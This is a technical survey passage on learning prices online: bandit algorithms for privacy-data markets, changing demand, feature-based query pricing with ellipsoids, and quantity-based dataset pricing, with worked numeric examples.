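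The second policy treats w as a context. If F(p) is the probability that an owner accepts p, the expected profit is F(p)(w − p), which is a straight line in w for any given price. The policy estimates profits at different values of w using ridge regression, which fits a line while penalizing large coefficients to keep the estimates stable when there are few observations.

Counting is more efficient if acceptance rates are independent of w. It estimates one unknown per price, while the regression line has two, and the collector has to try a price at several values of w to learn the slope. The regression has an advantage if acceptance rates change with w. Suppose the protection that reduces w to 0.6 also makes disclosure less harmful, so that costs now lie between 0 and 0.2. Everybody would then accept 0.2, for a profit of 0.4 per owner. But only 20% accepted 0.2 in the old counts, so a collector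 relying on them would still offer 0.3 and earn 0.3 per owner. *Dynamic Privacy Pricing* draws owners' costs from a single distribution, but in *On the Differential Private Data Market* (2021), each owner's privacy cost changes over time and she decides when to leave the market.

In simulations on real-world data, Xu and colleagues' policies earned the collector nearly as much as the best fixed price in hindsight. But when w changes, a policy could match the earnings of that fixed price and still miss the whole gain from adjusting offers to w. If w is 1 for half the owners in the example and 0.6 for the other half, the best fixed offer is 0.4, which earns 0.16 per owner. Offering 0.5 to the first half and 0.3 to the second earns 0.17.

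### Offers that depend on the worker or the record

The value of new data can also change as the collector buys more. In crowdsensing, people sell readings from their phones, such as noise levels or traffic speeds, and a second reading from the same street adds less than the first. *Dynamic Data Transaction in Crowdsensing Based on Multi-Armed Bandits and Shapley Value* (Xu, Si and colleagues, 2022) measures each worker's contribution by the Shapley value, the average value she adds across all possible orders in which the workers could join. For example, two workers might each sell a reading worth 0.6 alone, with the pair worth 0.8. Each worker adds 0.6 if she joins first and 0.2 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is 0.4.

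The collector uses these contributions to decide whom to buy from. It then chooses an offer with LinUCB, a UCB rule for rewards that depend linearly on a context. The arms are again candidate prices, and the context is the current value of the data. In simulations, the collector's reward was close to the maximum it could have earned. The Shapley value is a fair way to divide the total value, but it can differ from the value a purchase adds. If the collector already has one of the two readings, the other adds only 0.2, so paying 0.3 for it would lose 0.1, even though the seller's Shapley value is 0.4.

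Some data companies have paid everyone the same. Datacoup paid about $8 a month for access to a person's social media accounts and card transactions, and CitizenMe paid £0.09 for each item people reported about themselves (Xiao, Li and Zhang, 2021, *Locally Differentially Private Personal Data Markets using Contextual Dynamic Pricing Mechanism*). Xiao, Li and Zhang's method sets a separate price for each record. It assumes that an owner's privacy cost is a linear function of the record's contents and her privacy parameters. The privacy parameters matter because she minds less about disclosing a record that contains more noise.

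The owners in this model do not trust the collector, so each adds noise to her record before sending it. This is local differential privacy, which limits how well the collector can distinguish between any two records she might have had. Her answer to an offer also reveals information about her record, because her cost depends on what the record contains, so she sometimes answers falsely. If the privacy parameter for the answer alone is ε, she answers truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or 73% when ε = 1.

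In the first phase, the collector makes random offers, spread evenly between 0 and 2, to owners whose costs are at most 1. An owner with cost c who answers truthfully refuses an offer with probability c/2. If the collector scores a refusal as 2 and an acceptance as 0, the average score is c, so it can estimate the cost formula from yes-or-no answers. The noise in records and answers would bias this estimate, so each owner also sends correction terms, which contain enough noise to keep her record private. In the second phase, the collector offers the estimated cost plus a small margin.

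The proof that the corrections remove the bias averages over both acceptances and refusals, but the published algorithm updates its estimate only after an acceptance. Leaving out the refusals would make the estimated costs too low.

The regret bound is of order T^(5/6), apart from a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of records rather than offers. For a million records, T^(5/6) is 100,000, or 0.1 per record. The bound holds only if each owner in the second phase sells at least T^(1/3) records at a time, which is 100 for a million records. Xiao and colleagues count records because earlier results show that, when owners can answer strategically, regret cannot grow more slowly than the number of offers.

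They tested the method on more than 18,000 taxi trips that 30 volunteers recorded over three months. Each record contained answers to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the tip was at least 25% of the fare. After about ten rounds, the estimated costs closely tracked the true ones. However, the researchers gave the volunteers a linear function to calculate their costs, so the test does not show that people's real privacy costs are linear.

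### Changes the seller can predict

Some changes come on a known schedule. A seller who expects weekends to differ from weekdays can run a separate bandit algorithm for each. If T visitors are divided equally among G types of period, and the regret for each type is about √(T/G), the total regret is about √(GT). With 10,000 visitors and four seasons, that is about 200, compared with about 100 if demand were the same all year.

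A seller who knows how demand will change doesn't have to split its data by time period. If all valuations rise by 2% a month, it can divide each price by the current price level and learn a single relative price from all visitors. Similarly, a collector who knows that a record loses a tenth of its value each month can calculate that value, w, in advance and keep using its old acceptance counts.

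### Why UCB1 can miss a hidden change

Suppose a seller uses UCB1 to choose between prices of 0.5 and 0.8 for a song, and visitors' valuations are at first spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two prices earn an average of 0.25 and 0.16 per visitor. After a million visitors, UCB1 has shown the price of 0.8 to only about 3,000 of them. Then the song becomes a hit, and every later visitor would pay 0.8.

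The seller now loses 0.3 on each visitor offered a price of 0.5. But 0.5 sells every time, so its average revenue rises. The bonus for 0.8 also grows, but only with the logarithm of the number of visitors, which is far too slow to offset that rise. Unless 0.8 is due for another trial just after the change, UCB1 will not return to it in any realistic amount of time.

The usual remedy is to discard old data or give it less weight. A restart discards all data at fixed intervals. A sliding window keeps only the answers of the last W visitors, and discounting multiplies the weight of every past answer by a fixed factor with each new visitor. With a factor of 0.99, all the past answers together weigh about as much as 100 new ones. In the example, a window of 1,000 visitors would soon contain no trials of 0.8, so the seller would have to try it again and would discover the change.

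In 2011, Aurélien Garivier and Éric Moulines analyzed UCB rules that forget old data, either by using a sliding window or by discounting older observations. If rewards change only a few times and the seller knows roughly how many changes to expect, regret can stay close to √T. When nothing has changed, forgetting increases regret because the seller throws away good data and has to keep testing bad prices.

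### How much to forget

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out the best balance. They measure dynamic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with that of the best price at each moment rather than the best fixed price. No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low if rewards can change arbitrarily, so they limit the total change to a variation budget V. The total is the sum, from each visitor to the next, of the largest change in expected revenue at any price on the list. When the song in the example becomes a hit, expected revenue per visitor rises by 0.25 at a price of 0.5 and by 0.64 at 0.8, so this event adds 0.64 to the total.

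The Rexp3 algorithm runs Exp3 and restarts it every L visitors. In each period between restarts, Exp3 earns about √(KL) less than the best fixed price for that period, where K is the number of prices. With T visitors there are T/L periods, so learning costs about T√(K/L) in revenue. The best fixed price can also earn less than the best price of the moment, because revenues change during a period. If they vary by V₁ in the first period, the gap is at most 2V₁ per visitor. Over all periods, this costs at most about 2VL, where V is the total variation in revenues.

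A longer period reduces the first cost and increases the second. The two are about equal when L = K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor in K. If the number of prices is fixed, the regret is of order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). With 10 prices, 10,000 visitors and V = 1, the seller should restart about every 1,000 visitors, and the formula gives a regret of about 1,000.

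Besbes and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate. In the proof, visitors arrive in periods of length L, and one price, chosen at random for each period, earns about 1/√L more than the others. A period is then too short for the seller to identify the better price reliably. Nothing the seller learns in one period helps in the next, so it loses about √L per period, or T/√L in total. The changes between periods add up to about T/L^(3/2). Setting this equal to the budget V gives L = (T/V)^(2/3) and a loss of V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

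If V stays fixed while T grows, average regret per visitor shrinks to zero. If V grows in proportion to T, as it does when revenues drift randomly at a constant rate, total regret also grows in proportion to T, so the average does not shrink to zero. The constants also matter in practice. With 10 prices and V = 1, the proved bound on regret is about 337,000 for a million visitors. If valuations stayed evenly spread, the best fixed price would earn only 250,000 from those visitors, so the bound would not guarantee the seller any revenue.

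These calculations take the list of prices as given. When demand can have any shape, restricting the seller to a list of K prices also adds up to T/K to the regret, as it does with fixed demand. Balancing this against (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) gives K = (T/V)^(1/4) and a regret of order V^(1/4) · T^(3/4). For 10,000 visitors and V = 1, this gives 10 prices and a regret of about 1,000, compared with 464 when demand never changes.

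### Comparing with a limited number of price changes

Another fair standard is a seller who knows all the valuations but may change the price at most S times. A version of Exp3 for changing rewards loses about √(SKT) against the best such sequence on a list of K prices. Using a list loses another T/K. Choosing K = (T/S)^(1/3) balances the two losses and gives a regret of order S^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which is about 740 for four changes and 10,000 visitors.

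Dai and colleagues use menus of three options to reduce the rate to √(ST), apart from logarithmic factors, which is 200 for the same numbers. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the valuations. Their method uses the menu choices to estimate what each price would have earned, then passes the estimates to an algorithm called Fixed-Share. Like Exp3, Fixed-Share weights prices by their past results, but after each visitor it also spreads a small part of the total weight across all the prices. This lets a price that has done badly for a long time recover quickly when demand changes.

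### Drifting demand with a smooth peak

The lower bound for general bandits treats prices as unrelated arms, so a seller who knows something about the shape of demand might do better. In 2017, N. Bora Keskin and Assaf Zeevi studied demand that falls linearly with price, with a slope and intercept that can change over time. They found that regret of order V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) is again unavoidable when demand can drift freely, but they measured the budget V differently. According to Jiang and Zhao's *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026), Keskin and Zeevi's V is the sum of the squared changes in the demand parameters.

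Squares are the natural measure because, near a smooth peak, a price that is off by δ loses only about δ² per visitor. If a parameter moves up or down by 0.1 a hundred times, the sizes of the changes add up to 10, but their squares add up to only 1. Squaring does not reduce the total in this way for a steady drift in one direction, because the definition allows a long series of small steps to be counted as one large step.

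The seller does much better if demand changes abruptly between stable periods than if it drifts. If demand stays constant over each of s stretches, the optimal regret is of order √(sT), or 200 for four stretches and 10,000 visitors. The drift formula gives 464 for the same number of visitors with V = 1. This is because all the data collected since an abrupt change is equally useful, whereas drift makes every observation slightly out of date, and each change is too small to detect.

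Keskin and Zeevi designed separate policies for the two situations, so the seller had to know which one it was in. Jiang and Zhao's algorithm works in both, without knowing s or V. For d observed features of the product and customer, its regret is of order

min{ √(sdT), √(dT) + (dV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) },

apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no policy can improve on this. In this formula, V gives less weight to changes that affect combinations of features the seller rarely sees.

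The algorithm divides time into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. Within a block, it mostly posts the price that looks best under the demand curve it estimated in the previous block. Occasionally it experiments on a run of visitors, showing each one a price a fixed amount above or below the usual price, chosen by coin flip. In a block of 10,000 visitors with one feature, it experiments on about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors.

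After each experiment, the algorithm tests whether the old demand curve still fits. If it doesn't, the algorithm discards its estimates and starts again with short blocks. Detecting a change of 0.1 in demand takes about 100 visitors, and detecting a change of 0.01 takes about 10,000. The algorithm therefore schedules many short experiments to catch large changes quickly and a few long ones to catch slow drift. This approach loses little revenue when demand is stable, unlike restarting on a fixed schedule.

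The guarantee depends on knowing the general form of the demand curve, for example that the chance of a sale follows a logistic curve. It also requires the features to be independent draws from one distribution, so customers' tastes can drift but the mix of customers can't. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) doesn't assume a formula for demand. It models a firm that sells several products, sets all their prices at once, and sees demand only at those prices before revenues may change again. It still needs a variation budget, and it assumes that the seller's current prices do not influence how revenues change, which would be false if customers learned to wait for a discount.

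### When one shared valuation moves

Kleinberg and Leighton's search for a shared valuation relies on each buyer's answer setting a permanent bound on that valuation. If the valuation can change, earlier bounds may no longer hold. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam (2026), in *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments*, study this case by limiting the valuation's total change to a budget V. Their benchmark is a seller who charges each buyer exactly her valuation.

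The general results on changing rewards do not carry over to pricing, because a tiny fall in value can cause a large fall in revenue. If the shared valuation drops from 0.5 to 0.4999, a price of 0.5 goes from selling every time to never selling, and revenue at that price falls by 0.5. A seller who relied only on periodic restarts would keep posting a price that everybody refuses until the next restart. A rise in value is less damaging at first but harder to notice, because buyers keep accepting a price that has become too low.

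Feng and Rezaeimoghadam handle rises and falls in the valuation separately. The seller first finds the valuation by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, then posts a price slightly below the lower end of the remaining range. If a buyer refuses that price, the seller searches again immediately. The seller also searches again every L visitors to catch any rise.

The safety margin, m, loses the seller up to mT in revenue. A buyer refuses only after the valuation has fallen by at least m, so there are at most V/m refusals. The losses from the margin and from refusals balance at m = √(V/T), where each is √(TV). To detect rises, the seller searches every L visitors, which loses about T/L, while charging too little between searches loses up to VL. These losses balance at L = √(T/V), where each is again √(TV). With 10,000 visitors and V = 1, the margin is 0.01, the seller searches at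 least every 100 visitors, and regret is about 100 multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Regret would be much higher if buyers' valuations also differed at random.

The √(TV) rate is optimal up to logarithms. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) proves the same limit for a related buying problem, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. For example, the T rounds can be split into periods of length H, with the highest rival bid jumping by 1/H at a random moment in each period. A bidder who stays just above the old level loses an auction when the jump comes, while one who bids 1/H more overpays by 1/H in every round until then. Either way, she loses a constant amount per period. The T/H jumps use T/H² of the budget V, so setting H = √(T/V) uses the whole budget and makes the total loss of order √(TV).

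The problem is harder when buyers differ in observable ways. If each valuation is a weighted sum of d features and the weights drift, what the seller learns from one buyer may be out of date when a similar buyer arrives. Small changes in the weights can then leave the true weights well outside the range of a seemingly precise estimate. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam's algorithm keeps several estimates at once, each allowing for a different amount of drift, and experiments again when any of those in use is too uncertain. Its regret is of order d² + d^(3/2) · √(TV), apart from logarithmic factors. It requires the seller to know V in advance, whereas Jiang and Zhao's algorithm does not. For a single changing valuation, Renato Paes Leme and colleagues showed in 2021 how to set prices without knowing the rate of change, by checking the current estimate at random times, provided the limit on how fast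 the valuation can change never rises.

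## Pricing customised queries over personal data

If each valuation is a weighted sum of observed features, a seller can price an item it has never sold. A broker that sells answers to queries over personal data needs to do this constantly, because each consumer asks for something different. The broker may sell a given query only once, so it can't test 20 prices on 500 buyers of that query.

*A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (2012) describes a market in which consumers can buy any linear query (a weighted sum of the records) and choose how much noise the answer contains. The broker pays each data owner according to how much privacy she loses, and the price must cover these payments. Later work often set the price by adding a markup to the owners' total compensation, regardless of whether consumers accepted the resulting price. *Online Pricing with Reserve Price Constraint for Personal Data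 Markets* (Niu, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the broker learn from whether consumers accept the prices it offers.

### What a query costs and what it is worth

Niu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in the journal version of the same paper, give an example with four students who rated a course 2, 1, 4 and 3. A consumer asks how many ratings are above 3 and accepts noise with a variance of up to 0.1. Under its contracts with the students, the broker would owe them 0.3, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25 for this query. The broker would lose money by selling for less than the total of 1, so it might post a price of 1.2. If the consumer refuses, she leaves and the students receive nothing.

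The model assumes that a query with features x₁, …, x_d is worth

v = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x_dθ_d,

plus a small random amount. The weights θ are the same for all consumers, and the broker does not know them. For the features, Niu and colleagues use the compensations, because it is hard to compare the worth of a count and an average directly. The broker sorts the compensations, divides them into d equal groups and adds up each group. With two groups, the students' query has features 0.45 and 0.55. If the weights are 1.2 and 1.6, the query is worth 0.54 + 0.88 = 1.42.

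The reasoning is that a query that reveals more about the owners costs more in compensation, and probably also tells the consumer more. This is a strong assumption, because two queries with the same compensations get the same estimated value even if no company cares about the answer to one of them. But the broker calculates the features itself, so a consumer can't misstate them as she could her personal details.

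If the query is worth 1.42, a price of 1.40 loses 0.02, but a price of 1.44 loses the sale and the whole 1.42. If the floor is above the valuation, the regret is zero because the broker could not have sold the answer without a loss. Regret here compares the broker with one who knows what every query is worth, which is a stricter standard than the best fixed price. It also counts a lost sale at its full price, although the broker would have kept only 0.42 after paying the students, so lost profit is never more than this regret.

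If the broker knows the same amount with or without the floor, the floor can't increase the regret on a query. If the floor is above the valuation, the regret is zero. If the floor is below the valuation, raising a lower price to the floor keeps the sale and brings in more money.

### Learning a single weight

If the total compensation is the only feature, its weight is the ratio of a query's value to that compensation. Suppose the broker knows that the weight is between 0.2 and 1.4, and a query arrives with a compensation of 2. The query's value is then between 0.4 and 2.8. The midpoint is 1.6, but the price must cover the compensation, so the broker asks 2 and learns from the buyer's decision whether the weight is above 1.

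If the consumer refuses, the weight is below 1 and no query is worth its compensation, so the broker loses nothing and can stop trying to sell. If she accepts, the weight is between 1 and 1.4, and the midpoint will be above the floor for every later query.

If the range of possible values is wider than a threshold, the broker posts an exploratory price, which is the midpoint of the range or the floor, whichever is higher. Otherwise it posts a conservative price, which is the bottom of the range or the floor, whichever is higher. The table shows four queries when the true weight is 1.25 and the threshold is 0.1.

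| Compensation | Possible values | Price | Answer | Revenue lost | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 2.8 | 2 (floor) | Yes | 0.5 | 1 to 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 to 1.4 | 1.2 | Yes | 0.05 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 to 4.2 | 3.9 | No | 3.75 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 0.65 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.025 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

The last query gets a conservative price because it is too small for the remaining uncertainty about the weight to affect its value much. A larger query could still warrant exploration.

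Most of the loss comes from the one refusal. *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018) explains that, with one feature, halving the range gives regret of order log T, compared with log log T for Kleinberg and Leighton's search from below.

### Learning several weights with an ellipsoid

With two features, the possible weights form a region in a plane, and each answer cuts off part of it along a straight line, so the region becomes a polygon with more and more sides. With many features, finding the range of a query's value means solving two linear programs (optimization problems with linear constraints), which take longer to solve as answers accumulate. A more serious problem, which Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme (2020) identified in *Feature-Based Dynamic Pricing*, is that if the seller keeps track of the exact region, its worst-case regret grows exponentially with the number of features,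 because some sequences of products force it to explore for a very long time.

Their solution, which Niu and colleagues adopt, is to replace the region after each cut with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. An ellipsoid is a stretched ball, and it consists of all weights θ for which

(θ − a)ᵀ A⁻¹ (θ − a) ≤ 1,

where a is its center and the matrix A describes its shape. For a query with features x, the possible values then run from xᵀa − √(xᵀAx) to xᵀa + √(xᵀAx). For each query, the broker takes these steps:

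1. Calculate the compensations, the features and the range of possible values.
2. If the floor is at or above the top of the range, skip the query.
3. If the range is wider than a threshold ε, post the exploratory price. Use the answer to cut the ellipsoid, then enclose what remains in a new one.
4. Otherwise, post the conservative price and leave the ellipsoid as it is.

Suppose there are two weights, and their possible values fill a circle of radius 1 around the point (1, 1). A query depends only on the first weight, and the consumer's acceptance shows that this weight is at least 1. The smallest ellipse around the remaining half-circle runs from 0.67 to 2 in the first weight and from −0.15 to 2.15 in the second. It includes some weights that the acceptance ruled out, and it is wider than the circle in the second direction. But its area is 23% smaller than the circle's, and the broker only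 has to store a center and a matrix.

Repeated cuts in one direction would make the ellipse very thin in that direction and very long in the other. The broker therefore ignores the answers to conservative prices, even when the floor has pushed the price into the middle of the range and the answer would be informative. Niu and colleagues show that if the broker used these answers, an adversary who chose the floors could make regret grow in proportion to the number of queries.

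### How fast the broker learns

The guarantee comes from limiting the number of exploratory prices. Each exploratory cut in the basic algorithm reduces the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed percentage, which depends on the number of features d. The broker cuts only where the range is wider than ε, so no axis can become arbitrarily short, and the volume can't fall below a certain limit. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and the ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius R, the broker posts at most

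20d² · ln(20R(d + 1)/ε)

exploratory prices. The floor does not increase this limit.

An exploratory price can lose a whole sale, while a conservative price loses at most about ε. With T queries and d features, setting ε = d²/T limits the total loss from conservative prices to about d². Regret is then of order d² · log(T/d), provided T ≥ d. This holds even if a rival broker chooses the queries to cause as much loss as possible.

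The result also requires valuations to follow the formula almost exactly. To allow for randomness, the broker uses a buffer δ, which the random part of a valuation almost never exceeds. After a refusal at price p, it concludes only that the weighted sum is below p + δ, and after an acceptance, that the sum is above p − δ. It also lowers its conservative prices by δ. Over T queries this costs up to about δT, so the logarithmic bound holds only if δ is at most of order d/T, which is 0.002 for 20 features and 10,000 queries.

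If the noise does not shrink as T grows, regret is much higher. Cohen and colleagues combine the ellipsoid with a general bandit algorithm and get regret of about T^(2/3) for noise of a fixed size. Xu and Wang (2021), in *Logarithmic Regret in Feature-based Dynamic Pricing*, reduce this to d · log T when the seller knows the distribution of the noise. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than √T in a slightly more general setting.

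For valuations without noise, *Optimal Contextual Pricing and Extensions* (2020) also improves on the ellipsoid method, achieving regret of order d · log log T + d · log d. Niu and colleagues kept the ellipsoid because they considered the improved methods they knew of too slow for an online market. Their algorithm took 0.115 milliseconds per query with 100 features.

### Tests on film ratings, holiday rentals and advertisements

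Niu and colleagues first tested the algorithm on MovieLens, a collection of 20 million film ratings by 138,493 users, whom they treated as the data owners. They generated random linear queries with widely varying noise levels and calculated the compensations. They also drew the weights at random, scaled so that most queries were worth more than their floor.

The other two tests used nonlinear value formulas. If a query's value is a known increasing function of a weighted sum, the broker can learn the weights in the same way and convert the resulting price. For Airbnb, the researchers fitted a formula for the logarithm of the price to 74,111 records from six US cities. For Avazu, a dataset of 404 million mobile ad displays, they used the estimated probability of a click as the value of showing an ad.

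The table gives regret as a share of the total value of everything on offer. In the Airbnb row, the logarithm of the floor is 60% of the logarithm of the value.

| Test | Features | Rounds | No floor | With floor | Always charging the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 100 | 100,000 | 8.48% | 7.77% | 18.16% |
| Airbnb | 55 | 74,111 | 4.57% | 3.83% | 17.00% |
| Avazu, all features | 1,024 | 100,000 | 8.04% | Not tested | Not tested |
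| Avazu, relevant features only | 23 | 100,000 | 0.89% | Not tested | Not tested |

In the MovieLens test, a broker that always charges the floor price makes no profit, because it pays all its revenue to the data owners. Its regret of 18.16% is therefore all the profit a fully informed broker could have made. The algorithm's regret was 57% lower, so it earned at least 57% of that profit. Adding a little randomness to the valuations raised regret to 9.87% with the floor and 11.19% without it.

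The floor helped most at the start, when the broker knew little about the weights. With 20 features, it reduced total regret over the first 10,000 MovieLens queries by 13.16%, or by 10.92% with random valuations. With 100 features and 100,000 queries, the reduction was about 8%. In the Airbnb test, regret was 4.57% without a floor and fell to 4.01%, 3.83% and 3.79% as the floor moved closer to the value. The floor made no difference in the test with one feature, because it happened to equal the first midpoint and was below every later one.

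On the Avazu data, only 23 of the 1,024 features affected the value, and the broker took many early rounds to learn that the other weights were zero. The 0.89% regret is for a broker that knew in advance which weights were zero.

The theory does not explain the good MovieLens result with 100 features, because its upper limit on exploratory prices for the settings used is about 2.6 million, far more than the 100,000 queries in the test. The buyers in the tests were also simulated, and they followed the value formula exactly or nearly so. Actual Airbnb prices typically differed from the fitted formula by a factor of about 1.6, judging by its error on held-out records. If guests' valuations vary that much, the low-noise condition fails by a wide margin.

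### Consumers with different weights

The model also assumes that all consumers value the features in the same way. Suppose half the queries come from banks with a weight of 1.5 and half from charities with a weight of 1.1, and the broker starts by assuming a single weight between 1 and 1.6. For a query with a compensation of 1, it asks 1.3, and a charity refuses. The broker concludes that the weight is below 1.3 and next asks 1.15, which a bank accepts. The range is now 1.15 to 1.3, which contains neither true weight, and no later answer can restore the values it has ruled out.

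Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents*, give an algorithm that tolerates a few answers that don't fit the model. It discards a set of weights only when more answers contradict them than could plausibly be wrong. If C consumers answer inconsistently, regret is at most of order C · d³, ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm doesn't need C as an input. But if half the consumers are charities, C grows in proportion to T and the guarantee becomes useless.

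*Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Lykouris, Nietert and colleagues, 2025) studies a population with K types of buyer, each with its own weights. A buyer's type is drawn independently at random, and the seller doesn't observe it. The seller can't keep a separate ellipsoid for each type, because it doesn't know which one to cut. It also can't treat the differences between types as ordinary noise, since two types may value one query equally and another very differently.

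The algorithm assigns probabilities to many possible descriptions of the population, each specifying which types exist and how common they are. For each item, it draws one description at random according to these probabilities and posts the price that would earn the most if that description were true. It then lowers the probability of descriptions that predicted the buyer's answer badly. It also gives a bonus to descriptions that predict high revenue, so that the seller tests them.

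With K types, d features and T queries, the method's regret is of order K · √(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee better than √(KdT) when T is large, so having even two types instead of one raises the growth rate from logarithmic to √T. The method loses its advantage over a general bandit algorithm once there are about (T/d)^(1/3) types, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 20 features and 10,000 queries, that is about eight types.

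The algorithm is too slow for practical use because the number of possible populations is enormous. Lykouris and colleagues give an efficient algorithm with the same regret bound, but it requires the seller to learn each buyer's type after the sale or refusal. A data broker might be able to tell a bank from a charity, but that helps only if the labels match real differences in the weights.

A broker would also have to change the objective, because the algorithm maximizes revenue without subtracting compensation. In the example, a broker who charges 1.1 sells to everyone and takes in 1.1 per query, while one who charges 1.5 sells only to banks and takes in 0.75. After compensation, however, profit per query is 0.10 at the lower price and 0.25 at the higher one.

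### Consumers who return

A returning consumer can exploit the broker because it never reconsiders weights it has ruled out. Suppose one consumer with a weight of 1.25 asks all the queries in the earlier table. If she refuses the price of 1.2 for the second query, she gives up a gain of 0.05, and the broker wrongly concludes that her weight is between 1 and 1.2. It then offers the third query, which is worth 3.75 to her, at 3.3 instead of 3.9, and she gains 0.45.

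The floor limits this tactic, since the broker never sells below the compensation. If she had refused the first price, which was the floor, the broker would have concluded that her queries were not worth their cost and stopped selling to her. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' method can recover from some false refusals, but the bound on its regret grows with the number of such refusals.

Returning consumers can also combine answers. If the noise is independent each time, the average of ten answers with a variance of 10 has a variance of 1. A consumer who wanted a variance of 1 would therefore buy the noisier answer ten times if it cost less than a tenth of the price of the more accurate one. *A Theory of Pricing Private Data* prevents this with arbitrage-free prices, under which no combination of purchases yields an answer for less than the price of buying it directly. Niu and colleagues' algorithm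 does not impose this condition on the prices it learns. *How to Balance Privacy and Money through Pricing Mechanism in Personal Data Market* (2017) lets buyers ask each query only once. This prevents them from averaging repeated answers, but by itself it would not stop a buyer from asking about men and women separately and adding the results.

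## Pricing datasets by quantity and quality

Many customers want the records themselves, to train a model or run their own analyses, and they want different amounts. A seller who offers only the complete dataset at one price either loses the customers who need a small part of it or undercharges those who need it all. The seller can instead use a price curve, which sets a price p(n) for each number of records n.

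Each additional record usually adds less value than the one before. Chen, Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Learning to Price Homogeneous Data*, note that the accuracy of a model trained on n records often follows a curve of the form α − β/n^γ. With α = β = 1 and γ = 1/2, the first 100 records bring accuracy to 0.90, and the next 300 add only 0.05.

### Two buyers and two bundles

Suppose a dataset has 100 records, and each visitor is equally likely to be of type A or type B.

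| Buyer | Value of 10 records | Value of 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The seller charges 0.2 for 10 records and 0.85 for all 100. A buys the small bundle and breaks even. B gains 0.05 from either bundle and, by assumption, takes the larger one when two are equally good. The seller earns (0.2 + 0.85)/2 = 0.525 per visitor. If it sold only the full dataset, it would earn 0.45 at a price of 0.9, which only B would pay, or 0.3 at a price of 0.3, which both would pay.

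B would pay up to 0.9 for the full dataset if nothing else were on offer. But she can gain 0.05 by buying 10 records at 0.2, so the full dataset must leave her a gain of at least 0.05, and its price can't exceed 0.85. At 0.86 she would switch to the small bundle, and revenue would fall to 0.2 per visitor.

Selling to A therefore costs the seller 0.05 for each type B visitor. This is worthwhile only if more than a fifth of visitors are of type A, and the seller may not know that share at first. A constant price per record would earn less than the two bundles. The highest rate at which B still buys everything is about 0.0072 per record, which earns about 0.40 per visitor. Pei uses the term versioning for the general practice of offering several versions of a product at different prices and letting customers sort themselves.

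### Learning how common each type is

Chen and colleagues study a seller with N records and m types of buyer. The seller knows each type's value curve but not how common the type is. Each buyer sees a price curve and buys the amount that gives her the largest gain, if any amount is worth its price. The seller learns her type only if she buys.

A seller might know the value curves because it can measure how accurate common models become with different amounts of its data, and publish the results. It might learn a customer's type when she runs her model on the seller's computers or fills in a questionnaire after buying.

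With K price levels, there are about K^N possible price curves for N different amounts of data. If there are m types of buyers, the seller needs to consider only curves that rise at most m times, because buyers choose at most m different amounts under any curve. The seller can keep the prices of those amounts and charge for every other amount the price of the next larger one that somebody buys. Nobody then wants an in-between amount, because the larger one provides more records for the same price. Above the largest amount sold, the price stays flat, so some buyers may switch to the full dataset, but they never pay less than before.

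The seller still needs a finite list of these curves. The table shows how many curves it needs to get within about ε of the best possible revenue per visitor, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption about value curves | Curves on the list |
|---|---|
| More records are never worth less | (N/ε)^m |
| Any k extra records add at most Lk/N | (L/ε²)^m |
| One more record adds at most J/n to the value of n records | (J/ε³)^m |

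The last assumption is a form of diminishing returns. The seller considers every possible amount when n is small, but leaves wider gaps between amounts as n grows, because 100 extra records make little difference to a buyer who already gets 10,000.

If the seller treated each curve as a separate arm, regret would grow with the square root of the length of the list. Chen and colleagues instead estimate the frequency of each type. Since the seller knows what each type would buy under any curve, m frequencies are enough to calculate the revenue from every curve on the list. The upper estimate for type i is

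(purchases by type i) / T_i + √(log T / T_i),

where T is the total number of visitors and T_i is the number of past curves under which type i would have bought something. The seller multiplies each type's upper estimate by what that type would pay under a given curve, adds up the results, and posts the curve with the highest total. The first visitor gets all the data free, so that no T_i is zero.

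A purchase reveals the buyer's type, but a refusal reveals only that she belongs to one of the types the prices excluded, so the seller learns more from low prices. The algorithm accounts for this by increasing T_i only when the seller posts a curve that would sell to type i. A type the seller has rarely served keeps a large bonus, which raises the totals of curves that would sell to it.

If only a tenth of visitors are type A, selling just the full dataset at 0.9 is best and earns 0.81 per visitor, compared with 0.785 for the two bundles. With 10,000 visitors and accurate frequency estimates, the algorithm would still offer the small bundle to about 500 of them, reducing total revenue by about 13. These offers are unnecessary with only two types, since anyone who refuses the full dataset at 0.9 must be type A, but with three or more types a refusal may not identify the visitor's type.

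Regret is of order m√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, and does not depend on N. For four types and 10,000 visitors, m√T is 400. The seller avoids the T^(2/3) rate for a single price because it knows all the possible valuations, so demand can't have a hidden peak.

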